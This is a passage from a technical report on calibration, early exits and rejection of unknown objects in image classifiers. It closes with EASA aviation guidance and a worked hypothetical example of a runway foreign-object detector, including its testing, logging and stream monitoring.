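(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ),

where *p*ⱼ is the probability from branch *j* and *w*ⱼ is the computation needed to reach it. In the smallest CIFAR-100 network, branch 1 takes 6.9 million operations and branch 2 takes 14.4 million. If branch 1 gives "car" a probability of 0.50 and branch 2 gives it 0.95, the average is 0.80. With an exit threshold of 0.9, the picture now continues instead of leaving at branch 2. Branch 1, however, has no earlier branch to average with, so this step can't correct its confident mistakes.

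The extra computation has to be small, or it would cancel the time saved by exiting early. With 1,000 classes, a direct calculation would take about 435 million operations per branch, more than the 340 million needed to reach branch 1 of the smallest ImageNet network. Meronen and colleagues do most of this computation before the network goes into use, which reduces the part that depends on the number of classes to 100,000 operations.

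Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then calibration error, for the largest networks tested, averaged over a range of computing budgets. Calibration error is computed by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups weighted more heavily.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Caltech-256 |
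|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4%, 0.178 | 74.3%, 0.050 | 64.9%, 0.16 |
| Temperature only | 75.3%, 0.059 | 74.3%, 0.050 | 64.8%, 0.03 |
| Branch averaging only | 76.3%, 0.061 | 74.8%, 0.028 | 65.9%, 0.06 |
| Branch averaging and temperature | 76.2%, 0.032 | 74.9%, 0.022 | 65.9%, 0.04 |
| Full repair | 76.3%, 0.025 | 74.8%, 0.032 | 65.6%, 0.09 |

On CIFAR-100, the full repair nearly eliminates a gap of about 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and raises accuracy by one point. The ImageNet networks had less to gain because they were already fairly well calibrated. Meronen and colleagues think these networks are too small to overfit such a large dataset.

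The simpler parts of the method account for most of the improvement. Temperature scaling alone greatly reduces the calibration error on two of the datasets but doesn't improve accuracy on any of them. Branch averaging brings nearly all the gain in accuracy. Adding the Laplace approximation to these two helps slightly on CIFAR-100 and makes calibration worse on the other two datasets. An engineer interested only in known classes could reasonably leave the approximation out.

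For unknown classes, the Laplace approximation is the most promising part because it can lower confidence when an embedding is unlike the training data. The experiments don't show whether it does this well enough, because training and testing use the same classes in each of the three datasets. The approximation can't help with a tractor whose embedding lies among those of ordinary buses.

Meronen and colleagues also tested whether the repair improves the decision about when to stop or only the labels. They took the exit decisions from the repaired network and the labels from the original one. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 still improved, which suggests that the decisions were better, although Meronen and colleagues warn that mixing two networks can mislead. They also tried entropy and the variance of the predictions as exit scores, but both worked less well than the highest class probability.

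### Why two calibrated branches can behave differently

According to Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, good calibration at each branch isn't enough to make early exits work well. Consider two branches that each classify 1,000 pictures and get 800 right:

| Branch | Confidence | Pictures | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
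| B | 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| B | 0.45 | 300 | 135 | 165 |

Both branches are perfectly calibrated, because accuracy equals confidence in every row. But branch A's confidence can't be used to choose which pictures should exit early. With an exit threshold of 0.75, every picture exits at branch A, with 200 errors, and with a threshold of 0.85, none do. At either threshold, the same 700 pictures exit at branch B, with 35 errors, and the 300 that are most likely to need deeper layers continue through the network.

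Kubaty and colleagues prove that if every branch gave the exact probability of every class for every picture, all branches would produce the same output, and the deeper ones would have no purpose. The early branches of a useful early-exit network are therefore imperfect, in that they lump together pictures that later branches can tell apart.

Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a trained network, can't separate an unknown input from a known one with the same raw scores, because it divides all of a branch's scores by the same number. When a branch gives an unknown tractor and a real bus the same scores of 6, 1 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence in both from 0.987 to 0.86. If the exit threshold stays at 0.9, both continue to the next branch. If an engineer lowers the threshold to restore the network's speed, both exit again.

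Temperature scaling sometimes changes which of two pictures has the higher confidence. In an example from Kubaty and colleagues, one picture has a confidence of 0.45 with a close rival class at 0.40, and another has a confidence of 0.40 with the rest spread evenly over three classes. A temperature of 0.3 raises these confidences to 0.59 and 0.77, which reverses their order. Such reversals may explain much of the small benefit of calibration in their experiments, where the thresholds were set so that a fixed share of pictures exits at each branch and only the order of the scores matters. Calibration matters more when an operator sets the threshold to a specific chance of error, such as 5% under Chow's rule.

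Kubaty and colleagues calibrated an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, then deliberately miscalibrated it by multiplying its temperatures by 0.3 to make it overconfident or by 3 to make it underconfident. The overconfident version was more accurate than the calibrated one for the same amount of computation. The early-exit network with the lower calibration error therefore isn't always the better one, even on known classes.

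### A score for when to stop

They prefer a measure called Early-Exit Failure Prediction (EEFP). Ideally, the network would stop at a branch if that branch is right, or if neither it nor any deeper branch would be right, though nobody can know this in advance. EEFP is the AUROC with which a branch's score separates the pictures that should stop there from those that should continue.

To improve this score, Kubaty and colleagues run every branch on held-out pictures with known labels and work out the ideal decision for each one. They then train a small network at each branch to predict that decision from the branch's five highest class probabilities and the probabilities that earlier branches gave to the same classes. These small networks add about 0.001% to the computation. In the table, "stop score" means the network that uses their predictions.

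| Network and data | Version | Accuracy at 25% of computation | Accuracy at 50% | Calibration error | EEFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | original | 71.4% | 75.0% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| | calibrated | 71.9% | 75.3% | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| | stop score | 73.3% | 75.7% | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | original | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| | calibrated | 48.9% | 63.0% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
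| | stop score | 50.7% | 64.1% | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The stop score gives the best accuracy in both cases, although its calibration error on Tiny-ImageNet is twice that of the original network. EEFP ranks the versions correctly here, but it isn't a perfect guide. Another network, tested on ImageNet, had an EEFP of 0.76 with either calibration or the stop score, but was slightly more accurate with the stop score.

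Much of the gain comes from stopping early on pictures that deeper layers would also get wrong. When Kubaty and colleagues trained the same small networks to predict only whether the current branch was right, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at 25% of the computation rose from 48.2% to 49.1%. Training the networks to stop on these pictures as well raised it to 50.7%, because they could use the saved computation on pictures that deeper layers could still get right.

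Stopping when further computation would not help is sensible for saving computation but dangerous for unknown inputs. If the classifier has no tractor class, no branch can label a tractor correctly, so the ideal EEFP decision is to stop at branch 1 and output that branch's top label. A high stop score can therefore mean either that the label is right or that further computation is pointless. A person who reads the score as confidence will sometimes trust a label when the score is high only because no branch can classify the input correctly.

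A safer design would predict separately whether the current branch is right and whether any branch is right. It would label a picture if the current branch is probably right and reject it if no branch is likely to be right. Kubaty and colleagues don't test this. Like a deferral classifier, the second prediction might miss a tractor that looks like an easy bus.

### What calibration on known classes leaves open

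Their tests include no unknown classes, but they do include known classes in unfamiliar styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on the photographs in DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in six styles, and tested it on all six. These are four of the results:

| Test pictures | Original accuracy at 50% of computation | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, calibrated | Calibration error, stop score |
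|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.3% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Clip art | 28.9% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Sketches | 17.3% | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Quick drawings | 1.8% | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Temperature scaling raised calibration error on all five unfamiliar styles, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper states that it lowered the error. The original network was probably underconfident on photographs, in which case calibration would have raised its confidence on every style, including those where most of its answers were wrong.

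The classifier labelled only around 2% of the quick drawings correctly, yet the calibration error of 0.76 means that their stop scores averaged more than 0.7. By the EEFP definition, these high scores are nearly correct, since deeper branches would rarely have done better. But nearly every drawing that exits early has a high score and a wrong label.

The gap is wider for unknown classes, because calibration on known pictures does not constrain the scores of any others. Suppose 100 tractors reach branch B along with the 1,000 known pictures, and the exit threshold is 0.85. If the branch gives every tractor 0.45, none of them exits, but if it gives every tractor 0.95, they all exit with a known label, and accuracy in the 0.95 group falls from 95% to 665/800, or 83%. The calibration error on the known pictures is zero in both cases, and a larger calibration set of buses, bicycles and cars would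 not help distinguish them.

### More computation near the rejection threshold

Xia and Bouganis change which images get more computation, without adjusting the confidence scores. Their main system has two complete networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Averaging their outputs usually gives a better label and a better confidence score than either network alone, but running both doubles the computation.

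An ordinary exit rule would send every uncertain picture to the second network. For a classifier that can reject, this wastes effort, because many of those pictures are so uncertain that the system will reject them anyway. The extra network can change the outcome most easily for pictures close to the line between accepting and rejecting. The window-based rule therefore works as follows:

1. Use held-out known pictures to set the rejection threshold, for example where the first network accepts 80% of them.
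2. Mark out a window around the threshold that contains the nearest 10% of known pictures on each side.
3. Run the first network on a new picture. If its score is above the window, accept the label and stop. If it is below the window, reject the picture and stop.
4. If the score is inside the window, run the second network, average the two outputs, and compare the new score with a rejection threshold set for the whole system.

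For ImageNet classification with two ResNet-50 networks, the results were:

| System | Coverage at 5% selective risk | Selective risk at 80% coverage | Operations (billions) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 | 39.7 ms |
| Both networks on every picture | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 | 84.2 ms |
| Window rule | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 | 50.6 ms |

The window rule achieves most of the benefit of running both networks, with 20% more computation than running one. At 5% selective risk, it labels 570 of every 1,000 known pictures instead of 542.

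The improvement applies only near the chosen threshold. Farther away, nearly all scores come from the first network, so the system performs like a single network. An operator who later wants to reject more pictures must move both the window and the threshold.

The rule also works with branches inside one network. Xia and Bouganis tried it on the second, third and fifth exits of an MSDNet and got more coverage for the same computation than from the individual exits. They tested only known classes and did not use the first exit, where a window might have to be very wide if right and wrong answers get similar scores.

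One test of the two-network system on unknown classes used equal numbers of ImageNet pictures and pictures from outside ImageNet's classes. The unknown pictures came from OpenImage-O, which covers many kinds of object, and iNaturalist, which contains plants. The test used the energy score. Using two networks reliably reduced the share of unknown pictures accepted, while replacing one network with a larger one sometimes didn't. In another test, which counted both accepted unknown pictures and wrong labels on known ones as errors, the window rule again did better than a single network for the same computation.

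Unknown pictures can slow the system. A threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures lies where known pictures are scarce and unknown ones may be common. Many unknown pictures can then fall within the window of scores that triggers the second network, so that network runs more often than planned. Xia and Bouganis suggest collecting unlabelled scores during use and resizing the window to hold 20% of the pictures that actually arrive. This restored efficiency in their tests, but when it narrows the window, the second network also examines fewer unknown pictures.

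A wide window still doesn't help with an unknown picture that the first network accepts confidently. Suppose the rejection threshold is a confidence of 0.70 at both stages and the window runs from 0.55 to 0.85. Four tractors arrive, and the first network's best label for each is "bus":

| First network's confidence in "bus" | Second network's | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.987 | not run | | labelled "bus" |
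| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.575 | rejected |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | labelled "bus" |
| 0.45 | not run | | rejected |

The second network corrects the mistake on the second tractor and creates one on the third. It never processes the first tractor, which has the most confident wrong label of the four. If the first network scores 400 of 1,000 unknown pictures above the window, all 400 get a known label, even if the second network could have detected them all as unfamiliar.

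Extending the window to the highest possible score would fix this, but then every picture the first network accepts would also go through the second. If the first network accepts 80% of known pictures, the average computation for them would be at least 1.8 times that of one network, instead of 1.2 times. Only clearly rejected pictures would stop early. In a network with branches, the early branches could then reject pictures but not label them, like the gates of Peng and colleagues.

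## What aviation guidance asks about unknown inputs

Improving a classifier's confidence scores can't ensure that an unknown object gets a low score, so anyone who approves it for safety work needs other evidence of how it handles such objects. Aviation regulators have started to set out what that evidence should contain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning that covers airport equipment as well as aircraft. Its listed uses include detecting foreign objects on runways.

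### Guidance, proposals and law

Most of the AI-specific material is not yet binding:

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | guidance, which EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | proposal |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
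| EU AI Act | in force since 1 August 2024 | law, with duties that start in stages |

A company can use Issue 02 to prepare for an approval, but following it doesn't guarantee one. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or act under a person's oversight (Level 2), but only if the model stops learning before approval. For now, EASA won't accept machine learning in components at the two highest safety levels for aircraft, A and B. The proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds systems that can operate with no person present.

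The 2025 notice is a step towards formal rules. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) explains that it contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA includes the aerodrome regulation among the rules this work affects, so the framework could eventually cover runway equipment.

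The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lives. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the current start dates for the duties on high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the system. In aviation, these requirements apply through the sector's own rules, and EASA describes the 2025 notice as its response to them.

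### The conditions for which a system is approved

EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system and includes conditions such as geography and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the machine-learning component in more detail. For a runway camera, the operational domain might include operation at night and in light rain, while the ODD would specify the minimum light level, the maximum rainfall and the distance from the camera to the object. The limits can depend on each other, so an applicant might allow rain by day but not at night.

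Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather and a geographical boundary as possible ODD parameters. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the parameters and the kinds of data the system may receive. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, they contrast this with the approach of self-driving car developers, who usually build an ODD from driving scenarios.

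The operational design domain guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of inputs after installation. It is also a natural place to record when a calibrated threshold is valid, since its statistical guarantees hold only if later images resemble the calibration set.

However, an ODD defined only by light levels and weather can still include unknown objects. Suppose a maintenance worker drops a torch on a dry runway at noon. Every parameter is within its limits, but a classifier with no "torch" label can't name the object correctly. By contrast, a stone in thick fog is a known object in conditions outside the ODD. A light sensor and a rain gauge can help detect unsuitable conditions, but they can't detect the torch.

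An applicant could add a list of permitted objects to the ODD, but then the system would have to work out whether each new object was on the list, which is the same problem that makes near unknowns difficult. Monitoring the ODD therefore requires sensors for the operating conditions and a rejection check for the objects. Torens and Gupta also call for a check on whether operating conditions match the training distribution.

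To handle inputs outside the ODD, EASA asks applicants to plan for degraded modes, in which the system isn't performing as expected, as well as for normal operation. A runway camera system could stop automatic labelling in heavy rain and send every object to an inspector, whereas in good weather it would need to reject only the one object it found unfamiliar. EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so in both cases the inspector needs the time and authority to act.

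These principles are still difficult to turn into a working specification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into evidence about its machine-learning component.

### A runway classifier with three branches

The following classifier is hypothetical. EASA has not issued a list of the evidence it would need, so that evidence is inferred from EASA's framework. A camera beside a runway photographs objects on the surface, and a three-branch network labels each object "runway light", "bird", "stone" or "metal part". Only branch 3 can reject an input. An inspector goes out for every label except "runway light", because the lights belong there.

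If the software labels the dropped torch "runway light", nobody goes to look, so the software has in effect decided to leave it on the runway. EASA's Level 2 requires that a person can oversee and override such decisions, but an inspector can't override one without knowing that the object exists. The risk would be much lower if an inspector checked every object regardless of its label. Similarly, EASA says that AI tools used inside aviation organisations may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

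Suppose the applicant tests the network on 10,000 pictures, of which 200 show unknown objects:

| Branch | Known objects labelled | Of these, wrong | Unknown objects received | Unknown objects labelled | Error rate among labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 70 | 200 | 80 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 60 | 120 | 30 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 500 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 7.8% |
| All | 9,500 | 160 | 200 | 120 | 2.9% |

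Branch 3 rejects the remaining 300 known and 80 unknown objects. Overall, 97.1% of the labels are right, but the network gives a known label to 60% of the unknown objects. These errors lower the average only slightly because just 2% of the test pictures show unknown objects.

Separate error rates for each branch would still mislead. Branch 1 gives 80 of the 120 labels on unknown objects, yet it has the lowest error rate of the three because it also handles most of the easy known pictures and labels them correctly. An applicant who looked only at error rates might try to improve branch 3, although most of the silent misclassifications happen at branch 1.

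Branch 1 receives every picture, so its tests have to cover the whole ODD and include unknown objects that look like the known ones, such as torches. If it performs badly at night, the applicant could use it only by day and send night pictures to the later branches. Branch 2 should be tested only on the pictures that branch 1 passes on. Branch 3 should likewise be tested only on the pictures that reach it, and its tests should also count the known objects it wrongly rejects, since each of those leads to an inspection.

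Testing the later branches takes a larger set of unknown objects because not all of them reach those branches. In this example, only 45% reach branch 3, so testing it on 300 unknown objects would take about 670 in total. The test objects also have to be unknown to the classifier. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) rechecked 360 ImageNet classes that earlier studies had used as unknowns and counted as not overlapping with the known classes, and kept only 166. Many of the others were related to known classes or were the same class under another name, such as "ax" and "hatchet". Similarly, a loose bolt on the runway is not an unknown object if the classifier already has a "metal part" class that covers it.

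Accuracy counts all 120 errors equally, so the results also need to include the wrong label each unknown object received. If 40 of the 120 were labelled "runway light" and the other 80 "stone" or "metal part", an inspector would still find the 80, but the 40 would stay on the runway.

This evidence applies only to the exit thresholds used in the tests. Lowering the threshold at branch 1 saves time but changes which pictures the later branches receive, so the applicant would have to repeat the tests. A system that adjusts its own thresholds in use, like the one in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, would probably fall outside Issue 02, which excludes learning after approval.

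### Records that would reveal a silent error

EASA wants recorded data to serve two purposes: continuous safety monitoring and the investigation of accidents and incidents. For an early-exit classifier, a record containing only the final label would be of little use for either. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need:

- the picture, with its time and the light and weather conditions
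- the branch that answered, its label and its raw class scores
- the result of any rejection check, or a note that the check never ran
- the exit and rejection thresholds and the software version in use

Staff can use these records to trace how a mistake happened, but not to detect it. When branch 1 confidently labels a torch "runway light", the entry can look exactly like one for a real light. Detecting the mistake takes information from outside the classifier, such as a list of objects that staff collect during runway inspections. If the list includes a torch found where the classifier recorded a light, staff can identify the error by comparing the two records.

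Operators could also run the later branches on stored pictures that exited at branch 1, and look again at any picture on which the branches disagree. But this check would not catch the torch if all three branches label it as a light.

Random checks of accepted pictures can catch some of those cases. In the example, 120 of the 9,620 labelled pictures show unknown objects, so a random sample of 200 would contain 2.5 of them on average and have about a 92% chance of containing at least one. Reviewing only the rejected pictures would be easier, because they already go to a person, but it would find none of the 120. Checking more of the "runway light" pictures would make sense, because nobody visits those objects.

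### Monitoring the whole stream

Silent errors can increase even when a rejection check works as well as it did in testing. Suppose building work near the runway raises the share of pictures showing unknown objects from 1% to 5%. If the network still labels 60% of those objects, silent errors rise from 60 to 300 in every 10,000 pictures. This increase can't be detected from any single picture.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues tried to detect such changes from unlabelled batches of pictures. They compared the distribution of a classifier's scores in each new batch with the distribution from a period of normal operation. One of their methods fits a bell curve to each distribution, with an adjustment because scores can't exceed 1, and measures the difference as

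log(*s* / *σ*) + (*σ*² + (*μ* − *m*)²) / (2*s*²) − 1/2,

where *m* and *s* are the normal mean and spread, and *μ* and *σ* are those of the new batch. The result is zero when the two curves match. Suppose the mean is 0.80 in both, but the spread grows from 0.20 to 0.26. A monitor that tracked only the mean would register no change, whereas this formula gives 0.083. The operator raises an alarm when the result exceeds a chosen limit.

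They tested the methods on streams of 4,000 ImageNet pictures. Unknown classes made up 1% of the first 2,000 pictures and between 2% and 25% of the rest, depending on the test. With batches of 100, methods that used the shape of the distribution clearly outperformed one that tracked only average confidence. These methods worked about equally well with softmax scores and with scores from the extreme value machine, a distance-based classifier that can reject unknown inputs. With batches of 20 or 25, the extreme value machine's scores worked better.

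When Jafarzadeh and colleagues allowed no false alarms, even the best method missed the change in 5.68% of tests. Some alarms came late even when a quarter of the pictures were unknown. The researchers' explanation is that some unknown pictures have features that overlap with those of known ones. If every torch on the runway gets the same scores as a runway light, more torches won't make the distribution of scores look unusual.

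The delay also depends on how quickly pictures arrive. If the runway camera photographs 40 objects a day, a batch of 100 takes two and a half days to fill. Smaller batches fill sooner but are noisier, and even a batch of 100 is noisy when unknown objects are rare. Consider an ideal monitor that could count the unknown objects perfectly and raised an alarm at three or more per batch:

| Share of unknown objects | Batches that trigger an alarm | Average time to an alarm |
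|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 8% | about a month |
| 2% | 32% | 8 days |
| 5% | 88% | 3 days |

The top row contains only false alarms. A real monitor has only scores, so it would do worse than this. Stream monitoring therefore suits changes that last for days or weeks, such as a construction project, but it can't protect an aircraft from a torch dropped ten minutes ago.

With three branches, the operator also has to decide which scores to monitor. Scores from different branches aren't directly comparable, so each branch needs its own normal distribution. In the example, branch 3 receives only 890 of the 10,000 pictures, so at 40 pictures a day it would take about four weeks to collect a batch of 100. Branch 1 receives every picture and fills a batch in two and a half days, but shallow branches are often the worst at separating unknown objects from known ones. The operator could send the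 label immediately and run the remaining layers afterwards, for monitoring only, but this would give up much of the energy saved by exiting early.

An alarm from the stream doesn't identify the unknown objects. The operator could respond by suspending early exits and sending an inspector to every object, including those labelled "runway light", while staff review stored pictures from recent batches.
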